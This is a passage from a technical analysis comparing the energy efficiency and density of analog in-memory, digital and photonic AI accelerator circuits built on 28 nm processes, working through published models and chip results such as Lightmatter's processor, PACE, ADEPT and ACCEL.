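The model by Sun and colleagues, who work at KU Leuven in Belgium, captures this trade-off for 28 nm circuits. Two of its formulas determine most of the analog energy:

ADC bits = input bits + log₂(*k* × *FS* × √inputs)

ADC energy = (*k*₁ × ADC bits + *k*₂ × 4^(ADC bits)) × *V*²

The square root appears because the typical spread of a sum of many unrelated products grows only with the square root of the number of products, so the sum usually stays far from its largest possible value. Four times as many inputs therefore need only one more bit. *FS* is the share of the voltage range that the ADC covers, which the model sets at 0.5. The constant *k* keeps the ADC's own noise below the error already in the sum. It is set at 2, so *FS* and *k* multiply to 1 and drop out. At 28 nm, *V* is 0.9 volts, *k*₁ is 100 femtofarads and *k*₂ is 0.001 femtofarads.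 With these constants, the two terms of the energy formula are equal at about 10 bits, the same crossover that Rojkov and colleagues use.

The analog array in the model receives its inputs two bits at a time, so 8-bit inputs need four passes. With 64 inputs, the ADC needs 2 + log₂ 8 = 5 bits, and one conversion uses (100×5 + 0.001×4⁵) × 0.81 = 406 femtojoules. Each 8-bit weight occupies eight columns, and each column has its own ADC, so each output needs 32 conversions over the four passes. These conversions use 13.0 picojoules for 64 MACs, or 0.20 picojoules per MAC.

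With 1,024 inputs, the ADC needs 2 + log₂ 32 = 7 bits and uses 580 femtojoules per conversion. The 32 conversions now use 18.6 picojoules in total, but divided among 1,024 MACs, the ADC energy falls to 0.018 picojoules per MAC.

Feeding in each 8-bit input in pieces saves energy. By the same formulas, feeding in all 8 bits at once would require a 13-bit ADC for 1,024 inputs. One 13-bit conversion takes 55 picojoules, 24 times as much as the four 7-bit conversions it would replace.

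Adding the other components, for square arrays and dense data, gives these totals:

| Femtojoules per 8-bit MAC (rounded) | Analog, 64 inputs | Digital, 64 inputs | Analog, 1,024 inputs | Digital, 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADCs | 203 | none | 18 | none |
| DACs | 5 | none | 0.3 | none |
| Memory cells and one-bit multipliers | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Adders and accumulators | 15 | 253 | 1 | 245 |
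| Total | 241 | 271 | 38 | 264 |

At 64 inputs, analog and digital arrays are almost equally efficient. At 1,024 inputs, analog uses about 0.04 picojoules per MAC (53 TOPS/W) and digital about 0.26 (7.6 TOPS/W), so analog is about seven times as efficient. Digital arrays gain almost no efficiency from size because each extra product needs more adders in the adder tree.

These totals agree well with the curves published by Sun and colleagues, who report that the energy efficiency of analog arrays improves about tenfold between 32 by 32 and 1,024 by 1,024. The formulas give a factor of 11. Sun and colleagues found digital ahead at sizes up to 64 by 64, whereas the table shows digital 11% behind at 64 by 64. The model can be off by up to 20% for standard designs, so it cannot settle which is better at that size.

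Real converters may also use more energy than the model predicts, because its constants come from the most efficient ADCs on record. Houshmand and colleagues tested an earlier version of the model against published chips and found that the ADCs in several of them used about four times the modelled energy. With such ADCs, the 64-input analog array would use about three times as much energy as the digital one, but the 1,024-input array would still use only about a third as much.

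An analog array that is too large for the network loses its advantage altogether. If a layer with 64 inputs runs on the 1,024-input array, the ADCs still need 7 bits, and they alone use 0.29 picojoules per MAC, which is more than a digital array uses in total.

Andrulis, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design*, simulated this effect in a complete accelerator. They varied the number of products the array adds before each conversion, from 128 with a 6-bit ADC to 8,192 with a 9-bit one. Bigger sums saved energy on a large layer of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, but on a small layer the arrays with higher-resolution ADCs used more energy. Over the whole network, sums of 512 and 2,048 products were the best compromise.

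Researchers are also looking for ways to use coarser ADCs. Kavishwar and Shanbhag fit the ADC's range and steps to the sums that actually occur, rather than every possible sum. In a simulated 28 nm array that adds 256 one-bit products, their method needed 3 fewer ADC bits than earlier methods and gave a more accurate result. Rojkov and colleagues expect to save at least 1.5 ADC bits on floating-point numbers by scaling each product separately.

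At 28 nm, lowering ADC resolution saves less energy than it may appear to, because the fourfold saving per bit applies only above about 10 bits, where noise is the limit. In the KU Leuven model, going from 7 bits to 4 cuts the energy per conversion by 44%. The ADCs use about half the energy in the 1,024-input array, so the whole array would save around a fifth.

### Density and small complete systems

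Digital arrays are denser than analog ones at every size that Sun and colleagues modelled, even though digital adders take up a lot of space. With 1,024 inputs, the eight ADCs for one output occupy about 9,100 square micrometres according to the paper's formulas, a fifth of the area of the digital adder tree.

The analog array is much slower, however. A long wire takes time to settle to a precise voltage, and the ADC then needs time for each bit, so one 7-bit conversion takes about 51 nanoseconds. One pass through the digital adders takes about 5 nanoseconds. The digital array needs eight passes and the analog array only four, but the digital array finishes in 39 nanoseconds, while the analog array takes at least 205. Both need the same memory cells and one-bit multipliers, so the space that analog saves is a smaller share of the total area. As a result, the digital array does more operations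 per second per square millimetre.

Designers can make up some of the lost speed by adding ADCs. Each one can then run more slowly, which often saves energy, but the extra ADCs take up area. Andrulis and colleagues found that the number of ADCs can change the product of an accelerator's energy and area by a factor of three, and that faster accelerators need more ADCs.

Sun and colleagues also modelled small complete systems, each with one array, a cache and external memory, running the four networks of MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for very low-power devices. Averaged over the four networks, analog and digital had similar energy efficiency, but digital had higher density. Both came closest to their peak efficiency on ResNet8, whose convolutional layers use each weight many times. MobileNet and DS-CNN left much of the larger arrays empty, and the fourth network, made of fully connected layers,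 had to load new weights repeatedly.

This near-tie is the fairest comparison of analog and digital on complete networks at 28 nm, but the networks are tiny. Language models have layers with thousands of inputs, which would fill a 1,024-input array and suit analog much better, but the overhead of loading their weights would remain.

### What the old node costs an analog chip

A finer process hardly improves the energy efficiency of analog arrays, mostly because of their converters. Thermal noise doesn't shrink with the transistors, so a precise ADC needs about the same capacitance on any process. The model by Houshmand and colleagues uses the same two ADC constants for every process.

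Density improves at smaller process nodes. The densest analog design in the survey of published chips used a 7 nm process, but its faster type of ADC made it less energy-efficient than it could have been.

Staying at 28 nm therefore sacrifices much less energy efficiency for an analog chip than for a digital one, which is the best argument for analog computing on old production lines. In the KU Leuven model, the 1,024-input analog array uses a seventh of the energy of its digital counterpart, while moving the digital design to 7 nm would cut its energy to a sixth. A large, well-filled analog array at 28 nm could therefore compete on energy with digital logic two big process steps ahead, but it would be less dense, as it is even against digital logic on the same node.

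This holds only for the array itself, since the cache, the control logic and the circuits that process the sums are digital.

### How much of the lead depends on the baseline

In 2024, Lee, Zhang and Verma presented an SRAM macro with capacitors that has the highest efficiency reported for an 8-bit analog array at 28 nm. *IMC-CLINIC* reports 128 TOPS/W for the macro and 5 TOPS/W for a conventional digital multiplier, a 25-fold difference. The paper's three authors all work at EnCharge AI, which develops analog in-memory chips, and one of them, Naveen Verma, also helped design the macro.

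The figure of 128 comes from the 8,161 TOPS/W that Lee and colleagues reported in one-bit operations, which *IMC-CLINIC* divides by 64, the number of one-bit products in an 8-bit multiplication. This conversion seems reasonable, since *NVM-in-Cache* (2025) cites a resistive-memory macro by Hung and colleagues that falls from 1,286 TOPS/W in binary to 21.6 at 8 bits, a factor of 60. Verhelst and colleagues also report up to 120 TOPS/W for 8-bit work at 28 nm with capacitors, though Verma is an author of that review too. But the conversion accounts only for the number of operations, and an analog sum is still less exact than a digital one because the ADC rounds it.

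The digital figure is realistic for a conventional circuit. It comes from a multiplier by Taco and colleagues that runs at 0.8 volts, the same as the analog macro. Verhelst and colleagues give 20 TOPS/W for an ordinary digital accelerator at 4 bits on a 22 nm process, which is roughly 5 TOPS/W at 8 bits. A designer who is free to put circuits inside a memory array has better digital options, however, and the analog lead shrinks accordingly:

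| Digital design at 28 nm | TOPS/W at 8 bits | Lead of a 128 TOPS/W analog macro |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU, whole chip | 2.3 | 55 times |
| Conventional multiplier, Taco and colleagues | 5.1 | 25 times |
| In-memory macro, Peking University | 27.4 | 4.7 times |
| In-memory macro, Tu and colleagues | 36.5 | 3.5 times |

The first row also compares a macro with a whole chip, so it should carry the least weight. The last row probably understates the analog lead, because Tu and colleagues measured their macro with half the weights set to zero. The KU Leuven model, which assumes dense data and the same voltage for analog and digital, gives analog a sevenfold lead at 1,024 inputs. The best analog arrays at 28 nm are therefore probably three to seven times as efficient as the best digital ones, counting only the arrays themselves.

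The energy efficiency of 128 TOPS/W roughly matches the 125 TOPS/W of the digital in-memory macro on a 3 nm process, though the 3 nm macro is far denser.

Most analog macros are much less efficient than the one by Lee and colleagues. Sun and colleagues cite two with 8-bit precision. Wu and colleagues reported 37.0 TOPS/W for a 28 nm macro that represents sums as time delays, and Chen and colleagues reported 21.4 TOPS/W for a 22 nm macro. Konno, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured 35.0 TOPS/W in *A 28nm 1.80Mb/mm2 Digital/Analog Hybrid SRAM-CIM Macro Using 2D-Weighted Capacitor Array*. All three figures are close to those of the digital in-memory macros in the table, so a typical analog macro at 28 nm has no clear advantage in energy efficiency.

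Array size explains part of the difference. The 22 nm macro by Chen and colleagues adds up only 64 products per conversion, and another analog design in the KU Leuven comparison adds up only 16. A 22 nm design by Papistas and colleagues adds up 1,024 and has a reported efficiency of 1,540 TOPS/W. It uses 2-bit weights and 7-bit inputs, so each operation amounts to less than a quarter of an 8-bit one. Adjusting for that still gives more than 300 TOPS/W, but ignores how much of each sum the ADCs discard. The result is therefore better evidence that large arrays improve efficiency than it is for any particular 8-bit figure.

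Konno and colleagues combined analog and digital computation in one macro. In an 8-bit multiplication, the products of the highest bits contribute about half of the result, so an analog error there affects the result most. Their macro computes those products digitally and the rest with capacitors, so a 7-bit ADC is enough. The typical error is 0.435% of the full range without calibration. They built the macro for complex numbers, which radar and radio processing use, so its 35 TOPS/W may not carry over directly to a neural network.

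It also shows that analog circuits needn't take much extra space. The capacitors are a fortieth the size of the smallest the factory normally provides, and they sit in the metal layers above the memory. The macro stores 1.80 megabits per square millimetre, compared with 1.04 in Peking University's digital macro.

### Flash, resistive and phase-change memory

SRAM loses its contents when the power is off and needs at least six transistors per bit. Several other kinds of memory keep their contents without power, and some can store a whole weight in one cell as a conductance. In principle, these memories could hold more of a model on the chip.

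Verhelst and colleagues note that contract manufacturers have recently begun offering magnetic memory and resistive memory, which stores data as the resistance of a thin film. *IMC-CLINIC* lists analog prototypes with resistive memory at 90 nm and others with magnetic memory at 22 nm, so neither type of memory requires a fine process.

The main weakness of resistive and magnetic memories is that their cells pass only 2 to 10 times as much current when on as when off. For a transistor in SRAM, the ratio is about 10,000. Suppose the ratio is 5, and a column of 1,000 cells contains ten ones and 990 zeros. The ones contribute 10 units of current and the zeros 198, so the circuit has to pick out a small signal from a large background. The cells' low resistance also makes the total current high. Verhelst and colleagues conclude that the readout circuits often use more power and area than the memory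 array, which has kept these memories from fulfilling their promise.

Writing to the cells is another problem, because it takes more energy than writing to SRAM and the cells wear out after a limited number of writes. Such a chip suits a network whose weights stay in place for months, but not a model so large that the chip must constantly swap weights in and out.

The gain in weight density is modest so far. Konno and colleagues describe the density of their SRAM macro as comparable to that of a macro by Spetalnick and colleagues, which has 2.38 million resistive cells per square millimetre on a 40 nm process. At one bit per cell, a language model with 6.7 billion 8-bit weights would fill about 28 dies of 800 mm² with those resistive cells. It would take 37 dies at the density of Konno's macro and 64 at that of Peking University's.

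Read-only memory is much denser. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) cites a 28 nm design by Yang and colleagues that combines read-only memory with SRAM and stores 8.9 megabits per square millimetre. The same model would fit on about eight dies, but the factory fixes the contents of read-only memory, so updating most of the model would require new chips.

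Flash stores a weight as trapped electric charge and usually needs extra manufacturing steps. *An Analog Neural Network Computing Engine using CMOS-Compatible Charge-Trap-Transistor (CTT)* (Du, Du and colleagues, 2017) proposes avoiding those steps by trapping charge in ordinary transistors on TSMC's 28 nm process. Tests on such transistors suggest they would keep more than 90% of the charge for ten years at 85 °C. The design has 784 by 784 cells on 0.68 mm² and reaches 76.8 TOPS at 14.8 milliwatts in simulation. That would be about 5,200 TOPS/W, or 40 times the efficiency of the best measured macro.

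The analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) make this figure hard to believe. To reach 76.8 TOPS, the chip would have to read all 784 sums every 2-nanosecond clock cycle, which is about 390 billion readings a second. An 8-bit conversion takes 0.70 picojoules in the KU Leuven model, so the ADCs alone would draw about 275 milliwatts, nearly 19 times the simulated total. Even if the cells worked perfectly, the efficiency would be below 300 TOPS/W. That would still be high, because the design reads each 8-bit weight from a single cell, but no chip has demonstrated it.

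IBM Research built one of the most complete analog chips to date using phase-change memory. In each memory cell, a pulse of current switches a spot of material between a crystalline state, which conducts well, and a disordered one, which doesn't. Partial switching gives values in between. The chip has 64 tiles, each with 256 by 256 cells and its own ADCs, along with digital circuits for the steps between layers. It correctly classified 92.81% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, which IBM described as the highest accuracy reported for any chip with similar technology.

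For 8-bit inputs and outputs, the 64-tile chip does 0.4 TOPS per square millimetre, more than 15 times the density of earlier multi-core chips with resistive memories, at a similar energy efficiency. But Google's TPU had already reached at least 0.28 on a 28 nm process, counting its whole die, and IBM's Hermes core, an earlier phase-change design, needed a 14 nm process. If the node matters as little to analog efficiency as Houshmand and colleagues found, a 28 nm version of the 64-tile chip might use only a little more energy in its arrays. Its density would probably fall below the TPU's.

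## Does a photonic chip with 28 nm electronics beat a digital one?

An analog in-memory array saves energy only if each conversion between digital and analog covers many MACs. A photonic chip has the same constraint, and it also uses energy to turn electrical signals into light and back. The optical multiplication itself can take very little energy, so whether the chip beats a digital one depends mostly on the circuits around it.

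### The path of one number

*A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025), from IBM Research and two German universities, models these circuits for several kinds of photonic accelerator. To follow one number through the design, suppose an activation has the value 64 on an 8-bit scale from −128 to 127, and its weight is 0.5.

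The companion chip reads the 64 from memory, and a DAC turns it into a voltage. The DAC outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 volts, so 64 becomes 0.25 volts. This voltage controls a modulator, which sets how much of a laser beam gets through. The modulator passes half of the light at 0 volts and about 65% at 0.25 volts. The design uses only the range from about 20% to 80%, because outside that range the brightness no longer changes in proportion to the voltage.

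The beam then reaches the optical weight, which divides it between a positive and a negative output. A weight of 0.5 sends three quarters of the light to the positive output and one quarter to the negative. Photodetectors turn both portions into electric currents, and the circuit subtracts the negative current from the positive. The difference corresponds to 0.5 × 65%, or 32.5% of the beam's full brightness. Even an activation of 0 would give 0.5 × 50%, or 25%, so most of the difference carries no information. A filter removes this constant 25%, and the remaining 7.5% is the product.

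Beams carrying the other inputs reach the same detectors, so their current is already the sum of all the products. This current is very small, around 20 microamperes. A transimpedance amplifier turns it into a voltage the ADC can read, and the ADC sends an 8-bit number back to the companion chip. The amplifier adds about 0.4 microamperes of noise. Keeping the signal 50 times larger than the noise makes the results about as accurate as those of a digital chip with 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights.

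### PACE, a photonic chip with 28 nm electronics

The closest real example is Lightelligence's PACE, whose companion chip uses a 28 nm process. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes PACE as a 64 by 64 optical multiplier with more than 16,000 photonic components, and reports that it takes 3 nanoseconds per cycle and has an average accuracy of 7.61 bits. Liu, Hua and their colleagues work for Lightelligence, and one of them, Yichen Shen, claimed that photonics with 28 nm electronics could match 7 nm chips.

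However, each input has only one bit, either light or dark (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). The electronics compare each of the 64 sums with an 8-bit threshold to produce a new list of ones and zeros, which the chip sends through the optics again. This repeats until the list stops changing.

This procedure suits Ising problems, where the goal is to find the best setting of many linked on-off switches. One example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Noise can help the search escape a poor solution, and PACE adjusts its laser power and amplifiers to produce the right amount. Dumé reports that PACE solves an Ising problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best systems with graphics processors. That is less than two cycles, so the figure probably describes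 one step of the loop rather than a whole solution. Liu and colleagues report a roughly 100-fold reduction in computation time.

A graphics processor is a weak baseline for this task, because a digital 28 nm chip could run a similar loop at about the same speed as PACE, with many more inputs. In the KU Leuven model, a digital in-memory array at 28 nm takes about 5 nanoseconds to multiply 1,024 one-bit inputs by 8-bit weights and add the products. PACE handles 64 inputs in 3 nanoseconds.

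PACE's throughput is also modest. It does 64 × 64 MACs (8,192 operations) every 3 nanoseconds, or 2.7 TOPS with one-bit inputs. Feeding in 8-bit inputs one bit at a time would take eight passes and cut throughput to 0.34 TOPS, compared with 92 TOPS for Google's first TPU. The TPU has 16 times as many multipliers, which explains only part of the difference.

PACE shows that 28 nm electronics can drive a photonic array of this size. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Dumé gives its power consumption, so it is unclear whether it saves energy. They describe tests on optimisation problems rather than neural networks.

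### Lightmatter's processor, and what 28 nm would cost it

Lightmatter has built a photonic processor that runs ordinary neural networks, including ResNet and BERT. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the processor reaches 65.5 TOPS using 78 W of electrical power and 1.6 W of optical power. That is 0.82 TOPS/W, compared with 2.3 TOPS/W for Google's first TPU, based on its peak throughput and busy power. Lightmatter's figure is for operations in its own 16-bit format, while Google's is for 8-bit integer operations.

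The package holds six chips, four of which are photonic cores with 128 by 128 elements. Dumé gives the size of each core as 14 by 24.96 mm, so the four cover about 1,400 mm². Without counting the area of the control chips, the package delivers 0.047 TOPS/mm². The TPU's density is at least six times higher, even with its memory and control logic included in the area.

The speed of light contributes little to these results. Four cores of 128 by 128 elements do 131,072 operations each time they take in new inputs, so at 65.5 TOPS each channel takes in 500 million inputs a second, while the TPU's clock runs at 700 million cycles a second. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues point out that light only distributes the inputs in Lightmatter's design, while electronic circuits apply the weights and add the products. Temperature control is another drawback, because Lightmatter uses dedicated circuits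 to stabilise each of the processor's roughly one million photonic components.

Lightmatter's control chips use a 12 nm process. Logic needs about 2.9 times as much power at 28 nm as at 12 nm, by the scaling used earlier for Galileo. Analog circuits gain little from a finer process. Lightmatter does not say how much of the 78 W goes to logic. If half does, the same processor with 28 nm electronics would draw about 154 W, including the light, and achieve 0.43 TOPS/W. If all of it does, the efficiency would fall to 0.29 TOPS/W.

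The logic would also take up about 2.3 times the area. Lightmatter stacks its photonic and control chips vertically, so larger control chips would require a new layout. Chips stacked this way also fall outside the US definition of a mature chip.

### A power budget for 64 channels

The component figures that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues collected make it possible to estimate the power of a better design. They give converter energy per conversion step, and an 8-bit converter has 256 steps. At 15 femtojoules per step, one conversion takes 3.8 picojoules, which amounts to 3.8 milliwatts at 1 billion samples per second. Every channel has one of each component:

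| Component | Power per channel (mW) | Area per channel (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| DAC | 3.8 | 0.04 |
| Laser | depends on the optical losses | 0.10 |
| Modulator | not counted | 0.04 |
| Photodetector | not counted | 0.01 |
| Amplifier | 30 | 0.08 |
| ADC | 3.8 | 0.06 |
| Total without lasers | 37.7 | 0.33, including the laser's area |

This interface uses 2.4 W for 64 channels. A 64 by 64 array at this speed does 2 × 64² × 1 billion operations a second, or 8.2 TOPS, so its efficiency can't exceed 3.4 TOPS/W. The amplifier's power is uncertain by a third either way, so this limit could be anywhere from 2.7 to 4.6 TOPS/W. The power used by lasers, weights and memory lowers the efficiency further.

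The amplifier accounts for 80% of the interface power. In an electronic analog array, the ADC usually uses the most power, but here the detector's current is so small that amplifying it takes more power than converting it. The study doesn't specify a process for these components, so a 28 nm version might need somewhat more power.

A larger array spreads the interface's power over more MACs, so the efficiency ceiling rises in proportion to the number of channels. Matching the 27.4 TOPS/W of Peking University's digital macro would take more than 500 channels at this speed, even if the lasers and weights used no power. The optics limit the number of channels, in ways that differ between designs.

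**Microrings** are tiny loops of waveguide that each respond to one colour of light. Every input has its own colour, and every output has one ring per colour to apply the weights. To weight a fast signal evenly, a ring must respond to a band about ten times as wide as the sampling rate, so each colour needs 10 GHz at 1 billion samples per second. With typical rings, all the colours must fit within about 1,000 GHz, which allows 100 inputs at that rate but only 10 at 10 billion samples per second.

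**Crossbars** split each beam among all the outputs, dim each part with an absorber and merge it with parts of the other beams. With *N* channels, splitting and merging each leave 1/*N* of the light, so only 1/*N*² of an input's light reaches any one output. For 64 channels, that is 1/4,096.

**Interferometer meshes** steer light through a series of adjustable splitters. In a 64-channel mesh, a beam passes through up to 65 of them. If each splitter loses 0.23 decibels, or about 5% of the light, only 3% remains after all 65. The mesh also divides each beam among 64 outputs, which further reduces the light reaching each one.

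The study's formula gives the electrical power that the lasers need to overcome these losses:

laser power = *S* × 3√*N* / (3.1 × *α* × *r* × *Δw* × *c*)

*S* is the signal the detector needs, about 22 microwatts. *α* is the share of an input's light that reaches one output. *r* is the modulator's range, 0.3, and *Δw* is the range of the weights. *c* is the share of the lasers' electrical power that becomes light, only 9% for lasers attached to a silicon chip. For a ring design with *N* = 64, *α* = 1/64 and *Δw* = 0.71, the lasers need about 0.6 W. For a crossbar with phase-change weights, *α* falls to 1/4,096 and *Δw* to 0.26, so the lasers need 99 W.

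Holding the weights can also take power. A heater changes how light travels through a component, but it has to stay on. Heaters of 25 milliwatts on all 4,096 weights would add about 100 W. Phase-change material keeps its state without power. Combining the study's figures gives these totals:

| 64 channels, 1 billion samples per second | Interface (W) | Lasers (W) | Weights (W) | TOPS/W | TOPS/mm² |
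|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings, phase-change weights | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Rings, 2 mW heaters | 2.4 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| Crossbar, phase-change weights | 2.4 | 99 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Interferometers, 25 mW heaters | 2.4 | 13 | 102 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The two designs with heaters assume that the weights can use their full range, which is slightly optimistic.

Only rings with phase-change weights beat the first TPU's 2.3 TOPS/W, and the TPU's figure includes its memory and control logic. A digital in-memory array is a fairer comparison because its figure, like the photonic one, excludes them. The KU Leuven model gives 7.6 TOPS/W for such an array with dense 8-bit data at 28 nm, and the best measured macros reach 27 to 37 TOPS/W. Digital arrays would do better still with 4-bit weights, and the photonic design can match only 4-bit accuracy.

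The densities in the table compare well with the TPU's 0.28 TOPS/mm² only because that figure covers the whole die. The TPU's array alone achieves at least 1.1 TOPS/mm², three times as much as any of those designs.

Rings with phase-change weights also have a practical weakness, because rewriting wears the weights out. Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir (2026), in *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators*, put their endurance at 1 million to 100 million rewrites. A chip that changed its weights 1,000 times a second would wear them out in at most 28 hours. Heaters don't wear out in this way, but they take 1 to 10 microseconds to settle, long enough for a channel to process thousands of samples.

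Running faster improves parts of the budget. At 10 billion samples per second, the amplifier uses the same power, and the converters bring the total to about 200 milliwatts per channel. The same array would do 82 TOPS at no more than 6.4 TOPS/W. A crossbar with phase-change weights would achieve about 2.6 TOPS/mm², more than twice the density of the TPU's array, but its lasers would need about 375 W because a faster detector requires more light. Rings would avoid the crossbar's optical loss, but 64 channels at this speed would need 6,400 GHz of optical bandwidth, more than the whole band that such chips normally use.

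### How far can the optics scale?

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimated upper limits for each design:

| Design | Largest array | TOPS/W | TOPS/mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microrings | 100 by 100 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Crossbars | 100 by 100 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Interferometer meshes | 800 by 800 | 10 | 10 |

A single chip might not reach both the efficiency and the density in its row. Even so, only rings and interferometers could match the 9.8 TOPS/W that the study gives for IBM's Hermes, a working electronic analog chip.

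Some of these limits seem too generous. The interface alone limits a 100-channel ring design to 5.3 TOPS/W at 1 billion samples per second, and exceeding 10 TOPS/W would take more than 100 channels, according to the study. The interferometer figures are less plausible. In an 800-channel mesh, a beam would pass through 801 splitters and lose 0.23 decibels at each, for a total of 184 decibels, which no laser could make up for. A mesh of this size would need splitters with many times less loss than those cited in the study.

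Jahannia and colleagues, at the University of Florida, arrive at a much stricter size limit based on similar losses. They consider 4 by 4 the practical size for a mesh without amplification and propose joining many small ones. Their design regenerates the signal at every boundary between meshes, which adds conversions. They also note that the lasers stay on while the array waits for data. If a photonic chip is busy only half the time, a job takes twice as long at nearly the same laser power, so the laser energy per answer nearly doubles, whereas a digital multiplier uses little energy when idle.

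### Do more colours save energy?

In *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores*, Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues (2026) tested whether sending many colours of light through the same modulator saves energy as well as time. They are based at Queen's University in Canada and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi.

Their model has one modulator for each row of weights, and each modulator acts on all the colours. A passive router then sends one colour from every row to each of its outputs. A second set of modulators multiplies all the colours at an output by the same activation. Finally, detectors add up the products over time. For each level of precision, Morison and colleagues searched for the design that needed the least power:

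| Effective bits | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium niobate chip, TOPS/W | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Silicon chip, TOPS/W | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Lithium niobate is a crystal used to make fast, efficient modulators. The best 4-bit design uses 35 colours of light at 25 billion samples per second and splits each router output in two. It performs 2 × 35 × 35 × 2 × 25 billion operations per second, or about 122 TOPS, and uses 85 W.

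Adding colours makes a photonic chip faster but not much more efficient. At 2 to 4 bits, any number of colours from about 9 to 64 gives an efficiency within 20% of the best. Each new colour adds operations, but also receivers and converters, which use 39% to 56% of the power in the best lithium niobate designs. The light also has to spread over more paths. Optical amplifiers can restore it, but each has a maximum output that all its colours share. From 5 bits upwards, the chip needs a second stage of amplifiers, and amplifiers then use more than half of the power.

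At 28 nm, digital logic is far more energy-efficient than photonics at the same precision. The 40 nm digital in-memory design described earlier achieves 35.7 TOPS/W at 4 bits when scaled to 28 nm, about 25 times the best photonic result. The two figures cover similar parts of the system, since the photonic model includes lasers and temperature control but leaves out memory, the host computer and cooling. The comparison slightly favours photonics because the two precisions are defined differently. Effective bits describe the error in the output, and Morison and colleagues calculate that arithmetic with 4-bit inputs and weights corresponds to 4.3 to 5.1 effective bits.

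The model assumes present components, and better ones would raise efficiency. The most valuable improvement Morison and colleagues identify is cutting the losses where chips join, which they found raised efficiency by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The lithium niobate figures above already include this gain. Halving the amplifiers' power would raise efficiency by another 10% at 2 bits and 50% at 6 bits. Both gains are far smaller than a factor of 25.

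### ADEPT, the best case for photonics

*An Electro-Photonic System for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks* (Demirkiran, Eris and colleagues, 2021) gives a more favourable estimate. The researchers worked at Boston University, Lightmatter and Harvard. Their design, ADEPT, combines a 128 by 128 interferometer mesh with 22 nm electronics, which are close to the 28 nm class. They simulated a whole accelerator, including its converters, 400 MB of on-chip memory and the digital logic for steps between layers.

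The mesh takes in 10 billion inputs per second on each channel. For comparison, the team simulated ten digital systolic arrays of the same size, each running at 1 GHz, with the same memory:

| Network | ADEPT (W) | Systolic arrays (W) | ADEPT's gain in inferences per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, images | 22.5 | 109.8 | 4.9 times |
| BERT-large, text | 18.1 | 61.7 | 3.2 times |
| RNN-T, speech | 7.8 | 74.0 | 9.1 times |

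In this careful study, Demirkiran and colleagues set out to lower expectations. They found that the optical devices use only 10% to 35% of the power, and they call claims of a trillion inferences per second unrealistic. The study has weak points, but its converter figures carry over to a 28 nm chip because they come from 28 nm designs. For example, the team took a published 14-bit DAC that draws 177 milliwatts and scaled its power down to 11 milliwatts for 10 bits.

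One assumption in the ADEPT simulation is that each interferometer loses 0.04 decibels of light, a figure from a device with microscopic moving parts. Light passes through 257 interferometers, so about 9% of it survives. With the 0.23 decibels that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues use for heated interferometers, about one millionth would survive, and the lasers would need about 76,000 times the power. ADEPT therefore works only if a factory can make more than 16,000 of these low-loss devices on one chip and keep them all accurate.

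The other is the baseline, ten systolic arrays that achieve about 3 TOPS/W at their peak of 328 TOPS, not much more than the first TPU. They use about two thirds of their power to pass data between neighbouring multipliers, a kind of movement that digital in-memory computing reduces. If that movement used no power, ADEPT's advantage would shrink to about 1.6 times on ResNet-50, 1.1 times on BERT-large and 3 times on RNN-T. Dividing ADEPT's peak throughput by its power on ResNet-50 gives 14.6 TOPS/W, about what a complete 28 nm digital in-memory chip might reach under favourable conditions.

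Lightmatter's real processor has four cores with the same number of elements as ADEPT's mesh, but its measured efficiency is about one-eighteenth of ADEPT's projected peak. These are the best measured and best projected results. The gap doesn't measure the simulation's error, because the designs and number formats also differ.

### The energy of making the chips

Photonic dies have a clearer advantage in manufacturing. Fayza, Papa Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Photonics for Sustainable Computing*, estimated that making one takes 4.1 times less energy per unit of area than making a 28 nm electronic chip, mainly because a photonic die has fewer layers. They based the estimate on a plausible sequence of manufacturing steps rather than factory data, and two of the five authors had ties to Lightmatter.

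The saving is per square millimetre, however, and Lightmatter's photonic cores take at least six times as much area per TOPS as the TPU. Even at a quarter of the manufacturing energy per square millimetre, they would need about one and a half times as much energy per TOPS to make, before counting the control chips.

Fayza and colleagues reach a better result for ADEPT because its photonic part is small and fast. That part covers about 16% of the total area and causes about 6% of the carbon emissions from manufacturing. They estimate that ADEPT emits less than half as much carbon per million inferences as the systolic arrays, including a share of manufacturing emissions. The estimate uses ADEPT's simulated power and speed, so it depends on the same low-loss interferometers.

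### Where the enormous figures come from

ACCEL, a vision chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing, has a reported efficiency of 74.8 peta-operations per second per watt, or 74,800 TOPS/W. That is about 2,000 times the figure for the best 28 nm digital macro, although ACCEL's electronics use a 180 nm process. Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues measured the energy and time in *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (2023), so the gap comes from how they counted operations.

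An image enters ACCEL as light and passes through two etched glass plates, each with 400 by 400 points that delay the light by different amounts. The resulting pattern falls on 1,024 photodiodes. A circuit connects each photodiode to a positive or a negative line, which gives its signal a weight of 1 or −1, and produces one sum for each category. ACCEL correctly sorted 82% of the images into three categories (horses, ambulances and wardrobes). Each image took 72 nanoseconds and 4.4 nanojoules.

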